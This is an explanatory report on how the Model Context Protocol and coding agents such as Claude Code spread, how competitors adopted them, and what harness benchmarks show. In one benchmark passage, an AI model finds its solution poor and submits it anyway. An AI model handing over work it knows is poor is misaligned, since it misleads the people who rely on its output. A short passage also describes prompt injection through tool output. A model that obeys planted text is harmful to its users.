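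*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Most models completed more tasks and needed fewer steps when they also had MCP tools. A tool that changes a setting directly spares the agent from finding the right menu, whereas a web search does little for a model that already has everything it needs to answer a question.

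## How competitors adopted the protocol and built similar coding agents

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all announced support for MCP within three weeks in March and April 2025, about four months after its release. According to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, contributors from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI had begun working on the protocol within weeks of its launch. Den Delimarsky, a Microsoft engineer who later became one of the protocol's lead maintainers, said it "just clicked" for him because he could see what problem Anthropic was trying to solve.

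### What the three companies announced, and why

Microsoft moved first, adding MCP on 19 March 2025 to Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little programming. *Introducing Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Copilot Studio* gives mostly practical reasons. Customers could add an existing server in a few clicks, and their agents would update automatically if the server's owner changed or removed a tool. Because the connections ran through Microsoft's existing connector system, a customer's rules against leaking data would still apply.

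OpenAI followed on 26 March, adding MCP support to its kit for building agents and planning to add it later to the ChatGPT desktop application. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "People love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival.

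On 21 May OpenAI let developers connect its models to any remote MCP server with a few lines of code. In its demonstration, a model added skincare products to an online shop's cart. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) lists PayPal, Shopify and Stripe among the companies already running such servers. OpenAI expected many more servers, which would let developers connect agents to services their users already relied on. It also joined the protocol's steering committee.

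Google announced its support on 9 April. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" that was "rapidly becoming an open standard", as Neowin reported. That month Google also launched its own protocol, Agent2Agent, which lets agents find and work with one another. Google Cloud (2025) described it as a complement to MCP.

By December Google was also running MCP servers for its own services, starting with Maps, its BigQuery database and two systems for managing computers in its data centres. Bachman and Berenberg (2025) explained in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* that developers had previously needed to find, install and maintain servers written by volunteers, and that the results were often fragile. The new servers also let agents create and resize computers rented from Google.

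These explanations are mostly about demand and convenience. OpenAI and Google did not say they chose MCP because it was safer than an alternative. Microsoft did stress security, but it was largely supplying the security itself. At its developer conference on 19 May, Microsoft (2025) announced support for MCP across GitHub, Windows 11 and several other products, and joined the steering committee along with GitHub. It also contributed a design for a registry of servers and a revised authorisation specification, which lets people use their existing sign-in methods to give agents access to their data.

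This complicates the norm-setting argument. Anthropic's early release created a standard that other companies then helped secure, so a supporter could count Microsoft's work as a success for the strategy. But in this case Anthropic adopted the safer practice from a competitor.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

By late 2025, Anthropic's competitors depended on a protocol that Anthropic owned. An owner can change a standard to suit its own products or stop maintaining it. When Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation that December, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said that a neutral home would let developers invest in the protocol with confidence.

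The foundation's other two founders also contributed projects. Block contributed goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and connects to tools through MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for a plain text file of project instructions that any coding agent can read. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent products had adopted AGENTS.md since its release in August 2025.

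Amazon, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined the three founders as platinum members, the highest tier. By August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 247 member organisations.

According to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2025), the foundation's members and the protocol's maintainers divide control. The foundation's governing board decides how to spend money, which members to recruit and which new projects to accept. The maintainers decide what goes into the protocol, after considering proposals from the public. The foundation also has a Technical Committee, with one representative from each platinum member, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation its job is to set requirements for new projects and review applications. David Nalley of AWS has chaired the governing board since February 2026.

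A platinum member therefore can't use its seat to vote a change into MCP. Google or OpenAI would have to persuade the maintainers, as any outside programmer would. Anthropic keeps some influence because its engineer David Soria Parra remained a lead maintainer after the donation.

The Agentic AI Foundation has since grown from three projects to ten, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol. In October 2026 it added four more (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), including OpenSandbox, which the Chinese company Alibaba contributed to give agents a secure place to run.

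### Downloads, listings and use

Several groups have tried to measure how far MCP has spread. Anthropic published server and download totals in December 2025 and a newer download figure in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected server listings from six online directories for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. Kraishan (2026) copied the entire official registry, a public list where anyone can publish a server, for *Same Name, Different Server*. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports how often ChatGPT called tools through the protocol.

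| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 16,950, of which 8,060 passed a quality filter | Servers listed in six directories | Guo and colleagues |
| December 2025 | More than 10,000 | Public servers that Anthropic considered active | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | More than 97 million a month | Downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits | Anthropic |
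| July 2026 | More than 400 million a month | Downloads of the development kits | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | 21,643 | Servers in the official registry | Kraishan |
| January–August 2026 | A 98-fold rise | MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users | Agentic AI Foundation |

A development kit is a library of code for writing MCP servers or the applications that connect to them. Anthropic's two totals for December 2025 work out to about 9,700 kit downloads a month per active public server. Few of those downloads can have come from developers starting a new server, and many must have been automated reinstalls. Downloads can also understate use, since a company might download the kit once and run a remote server for a million customers.

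Soria Parra and Delimarsky reported 700 million monthly downloads for November 2026 across five programming languages, whereas Anthropic's figure of 97 million covered two. The extra languages don't explain the growth, because the five-language total was only a little over 90 million a year earlier.

Another problem is that many listings lead to nothing useful. Guo and colleagues removed 8,890 of the 16,950 servers they found, or 52.4%. Their filter looked for empty placeholders, unfinished templates, unmodified copies of other projects, and projects not updated for a year. The remaining 8,060 servers and 341 client applications make up the 8,401 projects they analysed, so "more than half" describes the original listings, not those projects. When they checked 500 entries by hand, the filter had identified the bad servers correctly 93.5% of the time.

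Some of the remaining servers may also have been neglected. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of them had been inactive for more than a year, which is hard to reconcile with the rule for removing abandoned projects. An inactive server can still work, though, and one that looks up a discount rate may never need another change.

The official registry has many entries like these. Kraishan found that 2,548 servers, about 12% of the total, pointed to code repositories that no longer resolved. In the same data, 59% of servers had been published in only one version.

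The registry appears to have grown quickly since then. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from a little-known tracking site, counted 78,140 listings in early December 2026, which would be more than three times Kraishan's total from August. The site could find install counts for only 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the installs it could measure. Remote servers often have no package to install, so some of the listings without counts may still be heavily used.

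Tool calls come closest to measuring use, because each one means that an agent asked a server to do something. Calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 alone. However, the foundation did not publish the number of calls, and rapid growth is easier from a small base. One user request can also produce several calls. To prepare a user for a meeting, for example, ChatGPT might check a calendar, search Slack and read some files.

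OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, but calls from ChatGPT users took off in 2026, as the company expanded the ways they could find and use connected tools. Development-kit downloads only about quadrupled between the start of 2026 and July. A common standard made the growth in calls easier, but that growth also depended on when OpenAI put the tools in front of its customers.

Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls a huge spike of interest in the protocol among programmers through much of 2025. Interest then shifted partly to the shell and to Skills, a simpler Anthropic format. He returned to the protocol in July 2026 because the new version was easier to build for and he considered its tools easier to audit and control than an open shell.

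### Coding agents after Claude Code

OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, on 16 April 2025, seven weeks after Claude Code. On 19 May Microsoft announced a GitHub Copilot coding agent that works in the background on GitHub. Google released Gemini CLI, another open-source terminal agent, on 25 June. Block's goose came out in early 2025, at about the same time as Claude Code.

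These products run the same kind of loop as Claude Code and share some of its features. Claude Code reads project instructions from CLAUDE.md, while Codex reads them from AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI shipped with a file named GEMINI.md. Both later gained subagents and hooks as well.

Agent Skills is the clearest documented case of competitors borrowing from Claude Code. A skill is a folder with instructions for a particular kind of task, along with any scripts or reference material the agent needs. The online shop might write one for processing refunds. Anthropic developed the format while working on Claude Code, which could handle general office work but often didn't know a business's procedures.

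Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) describes how its skills format spread to other agent platforms. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, and within weeks outside developers had written software to load them into Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December, and by October 2026 more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. This is Anthropic's own account, but the products it names are public and the format is distinctive, so it is fairly clear that the other platforms borrowed it from Anthropic.

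Other companies have also borrowed from each other. Alibaba built its terminal agent, Qwen Code, from Gemini CLI's open-source code. Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and others adopted AGENTS.md, which came from OpenAI. The foundation did not name Claude Code among the adopters in its launch announcement.

The evidence of copying is much weaker for the overall design. Codex CLI appeared after Claude Code and resembles it, but OpenAI had already released other agents, including Operator, which uses a web browser. The seven weeks between the two releases would have been enough to copy the basic idea, given that Cherny built his first prototype in days. But it would not be surprising if two companies with similar models built similar tools at about the same time. Subagents and hooks are also hard to trace, because programmers used both ideas in other software long before coding agents.

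Claude Code could also have sped up its rivals without giving them any ideas. A company that sees a competitor's product succeed may move its own release forward or assign more engineers to it. Internal plans from OpenAI or Google would be the best evidence of this, because release dates don't show whether a project was hurried or already due. Whether similar agents and a common protocol would have appeared anyway depends largely on what existed before 2025.

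### How much of the work agents do

Agents have become common in public code. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), the proportion of projects on GitHub that show signs of a coding agent at work is over twice what it was in late 2025. This share doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote, because a project where an agent fixed one spelling mistake could count the same as one that agents built from scratch.

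Agent-written code is hard to measure because it looks like any other code. Researchers usually have to rely on traces, such as the credit line that Claude Code can add to saved changes, and they miss an agent's work if the user removes the line or pastes the code in by hand. Companies can count more accurately in their own systems, but the results may not apply elsewhere. Wu's figure of 65%, for example, covers the product engineers at the company that makes the agent.

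Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and classified the work, using a system designed to protect users' privacy. Anthropic then compared the labels with automatic records of each session, which contained code changes for more than 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or changing code.

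The work became more varied over those seven months:

| Type of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% of sessions | 19% |
| Running and configuring software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Anthropic also estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. It warns against taking these prices literally. The changes could reflect better models, different users or both.

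In these sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People who seemed to know the subject well got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices.

Most sessions at least partly succeeded, but far fewer met the strictest measure of success, which requires hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or saved changes that match the request. Novices' sessions met it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. A session can succeed without leaving such evidence, so the true success rate is probably higher. Anthropic could not see whether anyone kept the code afterwards.

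People's jobs mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software workers met the strict standard 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Coding agents have therefore spread beyond programmers to people who would otherwise have needed a programmer.

The study excludes sessions that run without a person, such as scheduled jobs and agents started by other software. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. People also give the agent the most freedom in these sessions, so the finding that people make most planning decisions may not hold for Claude Code as a whole.

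## Tool calling before the protocol, and the likely course without it

Developers had most of the parts of MCP by June 2023, seventeen months before Anthropic released it. Models could request tools in a fixed format, and OpenAI and Microsoft shared a standard for describing tools, although OpenAI dropped it the following year. How much MCP sped up progress depends on how far these parts were from a standard people would use, and on who else was likely to build one.

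### How models came to request tools

In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google showed in *ReAct* that a general language model could run the agent's loop after seeing only a few examples. They prompted Google's PaLM model to alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, such as searching Wikipedia.

The searches kept the model closer to the facts. In a sample of its wrong answers to questions that needed two or more Wikipedia pages, none came from invented facts, compared with 56% when the same model reasoned without tools. But it answered slightly fewer of these questions correctly (27.4% against 29.4%), partly because it sometimes got stuck repeating a step. In a text game about household chores, it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points.

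With ReAct, developers had to write examples for each kind of task. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), ReAct's gains in the household game came from examples that closely matched the task, and even replacing some words with synonyms could worsen the model's performance. Developers also needed code to extract the model's requests from free text.

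Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained tool use into the model itself. In *Toolformer*, they had a model insert possible tool requests into ordinary text, such as a division for a calculator just before the words "29% passed the test". They ran each request and kept it only if including the request and its result made the next words easier for the model to predict, by a set margin, than including no request or the request alone. They then trained the model on the text with the useful requests left in. The finished model filled in missing facts better than GPT-3, although it had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

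Toolformer could not pass the output of one tool to another, and in the tests it made at most one request per text. It also learned to use its five tools in training, so adding a sixth would have required more training.

ChatGPT plugins removed that restriction in March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a company could connect its service by writing two files. One described the plugin in ordinary language, and the other listed the operations of the company's web API in OpenAPI, an existing standard format for such lists. ChatGPT showed the model these descriptions at the start of a conversation.

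OpenAI expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to AI and was working on what it called "an early attempt" at one. Two months later Microsoft (2023) adopted the plugin standard, so that one plugin could work in ChatGPT, the Bing search engine and Microsoft's office software.

Altman said the plugins lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI replaced them with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT, and the remaining plugin conversations ended on 9 April 2024, Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports. Zapier, which links office applications and built one of the first plugins, has since retired a second connection service, AI Actions, and now sends customers to its MCP server.

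OpenAI also said it was releasing plugins gradually for safety, so that it could study their use and risks in the real world. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or carry out prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the model reads to try to make it follow their instructions. Cherny later gave a similar reason for releasing Claude Code, so a standard from OpenAI would not necessarily have ignored safety.

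Plugins worked only inside chat products. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which gave developers a similar ability in their own software. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two models trained to recognise when a question needs a tool and to output a structured request. Willison (2023) described this as effectively an implementation of ReAct.

Google and Anthropic added similar features within about a year, but each company used its own format, and developers still had to write the code behind every tool. OpenAI warned that text returned by a tool could lead the model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have users confirm emails and purchases.

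LangChain, which appeared in late 2022, supplied many ready-made connectors, but only to people building their own applications. A Latent Space essay on why MCP won lists this limitation among the main weaknesses of MCP's rivals.

OpenAPI descriptions did work across applications, but MCP's creators considered them too granular for a model, because they list a service's operations without separating the tools that a model should choose from the data that a user or application should supply. OpenAPI was also less clear about how to log in. Kenton Varda, an engineer at Cloudflare, argued that MCP's big advantage was that an agent's harness could log in to a service it had never encountered and keep the key hidden from the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). MCP launched without a login standard, so this advantage can't explain its adoption in the first four months.

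### The model for MCP's design

MCP's design came largely from the Language Server Protocol, a standard for code editors. An editor needs detailed information about a programming language to complete words or find mistakes, and editor makers once had to add support for each language separately. The developers of Microsoft's VS Code connected two language servers, programs that supply this information, and then designed a common protocol so that one server could work with many editors. Eclipse's *Language Server Protocol* gives this history.

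In July 2024 Soria Parra was working on an internal project related to the Language Server Protocol (LSP), and he was tired of copying text by hand between Claude's desktop application and his code editor. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, he explains how the project and this frustration led him to the idea for MCP. He and Spahr-Summers borrowed LSP's message format and two-way communication, and looked at complaints about LSP. It did not cover how a model chooses a tool, so they put most of their design work into what a server could offer an AI application.

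MCP's success probably did not depend on its exact design, and a rival protocol with somewhat different details could probably have worked too. MCP's creators had servers keep a record of each session because they expected AI applications to need this more over time. The maintainers removed those sessions in July 2026, long after Anthropic's competitors had adopted the protocol.

### Coding agents before February 2025

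Programmers could already use several coding agents when Claude Code came out.

| Agent | Release | What it added | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 2023 | Edited files from the terminal and saved each change to the project's history | The programmer usually chose the files and led each step |
| Devin, from the start-up Cognition | Announced March 2024, on general sale that December | Worked alone on a remote computer with a terminal, an editor and a browser | Failed most test problems and cost $500 a month |
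| SWE-agent, from Princeton | April 2024 | Gave a model simple commands for searching, editing and testing a project | Failed most test problems and was mainly a research tool |
| Cursor's agent | November 2024 | Found files and ran commands inside a popular editor | Tied users to one editor |
| GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Preview, February 2025 | Read the errors its changes caused and tried again | Began only in a test version of VS Code |

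Devin solved about 14% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and SWE-agent solved about 12.5% of the full collection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a simple harness, solved 63.7% of SWE-bench Verified, an easier subset that leaves out unclear problems. The gap is still large enough to suggest that much of the improvement came from better models.

GitHub released its agent mode 18 days before Anthropic released Claude Code, and on the day of its own release it also previewed a background agent, which it launched in May as the Copilot coding agent. Google had announced Jules, another background coding agent, in December 2024. These plans can't have been responses to Claude Code's release.

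### How to estimate the acceleration

Four kinds of evidence can help estimate how long the industry would have taken without a particular release:

- **Precursors.** If only a small step was missing, someone else would probably have taken it soon.
- **Parallel projects.** Other teams that had started on the same thing before the release make a short delay more likely.
- **Rivals' speed in switching.** Companies that adopt a competitor's work quickly probably have nothing better ready.
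- **Substitutes.** If another method does the job well enough, a long delay to one standard may hardly slow agents down.

Two people built MCP within a few months from known parts, so its precursors were already close to it. The failure of plugins shows that a technically similar standard could still attract too little use. But models were worse at using tools in 2023, so plugins may have come too early. If so, the same idea would have had a better chance in 2025.

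There is less evidence of parallel projects. Latent Space's essay names LangChain, the start-up Composio and Meta's Llama Stack as competitors, but none of the largest AI companies had published a close equivalent by November 2024.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google announced support for MCP about four months after its launch. Supporting it probably took them little work, because their models could already call tools. The timing is poor evidence of when they would have published their own standard, since MCP removed most of their reason to build one.

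### Three courses without MCP

The table gives rough ranges for three possible courses, in months later than what actually happened. All the figures are judgments. "Common standard" means that one connector could work with the main products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. All four had committed to this by April 2025. The other two columns are about how much later agents would have come to use outside services, such as a company's database, as much as they do now.

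| Without MCP | Common standard | Coding agents using outside services | Chat products using outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's standard wins | 6–15 months later | 1–3 months later | 3–9 months later |
| Several standards persist | Still none in late 2026 | 1–4 months later | 3–12 months later |
| Agents use command lines and ordinary web interfaces | Little need for one | 0–2 months later | 6–12 months later |

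Without MCP, another large company might have published a similar protocol in 2025, and its competitors might have accepted it. If OpenAI had started in January, taken five months to build the protocol, as Anthropic did from July to November 2024, and needed four more to win over its competitors, a common standard would have arrived around October 2025, six months later than it did. A false start or a competitor that held out could have added another nine months.

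OpenAI and Google were both willing to publish open formats, as AGENTS.md and Agent2Agent show. But Agent2Agent does a different job from MCP, so it is weak evidence that Google had a competing design. In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Block each approached the Linux Foundation without knowing the others were doing the same, according to Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*. That suggests a shared interest in neutral standards, although all three depended on MCP by then.

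The main reason to expect a longer delay is that popularity is hard to produce on purpose. Interest in MCP died down after its launch and recovered only when a conference workshop in late February 2025 spread online. Latent Space, which helped arrange the workshop, reported almost 300,000 combined views in a week. It may overrate its own event, but its account implies that even a good standard from a well-liked company can stall. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* compares OpenAI's adoption of MCP with Apple's adoption of USB. The first USB standard appeared in January 1996 and spread slowly until Apple released a computer with only USB ports in August 1998.

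One possible course is that each AI company keeps its own way to add tools, as in 2023 and 2024. A large service would support every method, while a small one might support only ChatGPT's.

Even so, several standards would save much of the work that one standard saves. Suppose ten applications were split among three standards and each of 1,000 tools had to support all three. Developers would need 3,000 adapters for the tools and ten for the applications, or 3,010 in total, compared with 1,010 under one standard and 10,000 connectors with none. Language models could also write many of the extra adapters. When Anthropic launched MCP, it advertised that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could quickly build MCP servers, and a model that can do that could probably write adapters for other standards.

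Coding agents went through a small version of this with their separate instruction files, but the products still spread. Dubach also warns that a winning standard can split up later. The USB-C plug became universal, but cables that look identical carry very different amounts of power and data.

**Agents use command lines and ordinary web interfaces.** Some programmers argue that agents never needed MCP. Eric Holmes, quoted in Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026), calls MCP a dying standard with no real-world benefit, and argues that models are already good at using command-line programs because their training included millions of manual pages and scripts. Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, considers GitHub's MCP server usually worse than its command-line program, but grants that an MCP server makes sense when no easy command-line program exists, and that an application without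 a shell has no other choice.

Experiments support the narrower case. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared agents using a shell with agents using a set of purpose-built tools on office tasks. On one collection of tasks, requests and results used a median of 9,000 tokens per task with the shell and 19,600 with the tools. On another, they used 10,400 with the shell and 15,600 with the tools. About nine in ten requests succeeded either way, though a successful request does not always lead to a finished task.

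*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents that operated Android phones through a shell, with and without four extra tools. The tools raised GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate by 12 to 14 percentage points, but changed the other results by no more than 1.4 points. GPT-5.3 Codex was the weakest model when it had only the shell, partly because it made mistakes with quotation marks in commands. The models of early 2025 were weaker still, so they might have needed purpose-built tools more than these studies suggest.

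A popular estimate that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens as the command line is less reliable. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) notes that the people who measured it attributed the difference to long tool lists and many requests. Both vary between set-ups, and tool search has since reduced the problem of long tool lists.

MCP's defenders respond that the command line works best for well-known programs such as GitHub's, which models have seen many times in training, unlike a company's private programs. *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (chrlschn, 2026) argues that agents have to load instructions for private programs too, which creates the same context problem as MCP without providing its structure. It adds that critics often have local servers in mind, and that a remote server shared by a whole organisation is a very different case.

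Without MCP, chat products would have had the most trouble. ChatGPT could run code from 2023, but OpenAI blocked that code from the internet for safety, so it could not reach a user's accounts. Connecting it to those accounts safely would have required much of what MCP now provides, including a login that hides the user's keys from the model.

Without MCP, coding agents would most likely have relied mainly on the shell, as many do now, while chat products would have waited for another company's standard or used several. If so, MCP brought a common standard forward by at least six months and sped up the use of outside services by perhaps 3–9 months in chat products and 0–3 months in coding agents.

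### What Claude Code brought forward

Claude Code probably brought capable coding agents into ordinary use 0–3 months earlier than would have happened without it. Cursor's agent was already on sale, GitHub's was in preview, and Google and GitHub were working on background agents. Cursor and Copilot also offered Claude models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon after its release. If Anthropic had kept Claude Code private, programmers could still have used the same model through a competitor's agent.

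Claude Code may have had a larger effect on how programmers work. It let them hand over a whole task from the terminal and leave the model to choose the steps. Aider expected more direction from the user, Cursor's agent worked inside an editor, and Devin was expensive. OpenAI and Google released their terminal agents only after Claude Code, and may have hurried or redesigned them because of it. For this way of working, a delay of 1–6 months without Claude Code is more plausible, though this estimate is also a judgment. If both companies had already planned those releases for the same dates, the delay would probably have been closer to one month.

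### Why the two estimates differ

A common standard requires competitors to agree, but Cursor, GitHub and Anthropic could each sell coding agents without waiting for the others. Companies also earn money directly from agents and gain less from giving away a protocol that helps their competitors, which may be why many firms were building coding agents in 2024 and few were building anything like MCP.

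The evidence about Claude Code is also better, because products released before it show where competitors were heading. Nobody can know what standard OpenAI would have published if MCP had not existed, so the range for MCP is wider as well as higher.

Agents had other ways to reach many of the services that MCP connects, so a standard that arrived a year earlier may have brought forward the use of those services by only a few months. The effect also depends on which uses came earlier. Two months' earlier use of coding agents could matter more than six months' earlier use of a database connector in a chat window, because coding agents can edit files and run commands on a user's own machine, and AI companies use them in their own research.

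## Does a harness raise a model's ability or only its use?

Claude Code may have improved what agents could do, as well as bringing coding agents to people a few months early. Its release raised agents' abilities if the same model programs much better in Claude Code than in a simpler harness. Researchers can test this by running one model on the same tasks in two harnesses. Any difference in the results then comes from the harness, from the tokens and time that each set-up allowed, or from chance.

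Chance plays a large part in benchmark scores because a model may take different steps each time it attempts a task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 percentage points. The Chinese company Zhipu advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for its own harness, a difference that could appear between two runs of the same product.

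The result also depends on which harness Claude Code is compared with. The most useful comparison is with a plain loop such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell and little else. It comes from the team behind SWE-agent, a harness older than Claude Code.

### METR's test on long software tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. In February 2026 METR checked whether the companies' own harnesses lengthen this horizon.

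METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own harness. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

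A bootstrap sample is a set of tasks drawn at random from the test itself, with repeats allowed. For a test of 100 tasks, a computer draws 100, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates both time horizons for that sample. Over many such samples, the share in which Claude Code has the longer time horizon shows how far the ranking depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

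A share of 50.7% is close to a coin toss, so the test gives no reason to prefer either harness for Opus 4.5. Codex lost to Triframe in 85.5% of samples, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Both percentages are shares of samples, not of tasks solved, and they don't measure the size of any gap between the harnesses.

METR tested Opus 4.5 with a budget of 8 million tokens. Claude Code might have needed more, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

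The companies' products may also have failed to do better because METR's test had no programmer, whereas programmers normally check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Claude Code may help more when someone is there to correct it.

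### Similar scores at very different costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For each model, the pass rates in any two harnesses differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Token use differed far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Block's goose for each task solved. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of the models, the estimates are 21,000 to 40,000 tokens for goose and 733,000 to 1.84 million for OpenCode. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) traces this mainly to the amount of text in each call to the model, although the harnesses may also count tokens differently.

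A single comparison might miss improvements from years of work on a harness. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, therefore tested 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code. They ran the same model on their own server throughout and gave each release the same 50 SWE-bench Verified problems twice, for 3,500 runs.

The releases solved 30.5% of the problems on average. The worst solved 23%, and the best, an early one, solved 39%. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.23). Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

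The test's design may have put the newer releases at a disadvantage. Every run stopped after ten minutes, and later versions made 18% more calls to the model. Alibaba may also have been adapting the harness to newer models than the one tested. Some of the new code, such as support for menus in other languages, had nothing to do with fixing bugs.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran some of these combinations unchanged, a control that most of these experiments lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many.

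The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 mostly easier tasks, it solved 95.1% with Claude Code, 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% with OpenCode. Across four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points.

They did find a few large effects, but their direction depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with a small Qwen model, whose answers often hit a length limit that OpenCode did not work around. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

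*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with three models on 642 harder software tasks. The gap between the best and worst of three harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest model. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could not have helped them much.

### CORE-Bench and the doubled score

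CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's team first tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the team's own harness, and the model scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%.

The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains how that score became 95%. Eight answers marked wrong were right, and some had been rejected over tiny rounding differences. The team also removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. Comparing 42% with 95% would overstate the effect of Claude Code, since the team reported corrected grades only for that set-up.

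Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 gained less, rising from 44% and 33% in CORE-Agent to 62% and 47% in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent. The team suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hold stronger models back.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later repaired the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They corrected or removed tasks that had errors or that an agent could answer with a shortcut, and added ten new ones. The new version has 39 tasks.

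| Model | In CORE-Agent | In its own company's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) |

Opus 4.5's gain from Claude Code fell from 36 points to about 8, or three tasks. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from the old tasks and grading or from details of the first run. The Claude models also used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, so even the remaining gain may not be due to the harness alone.

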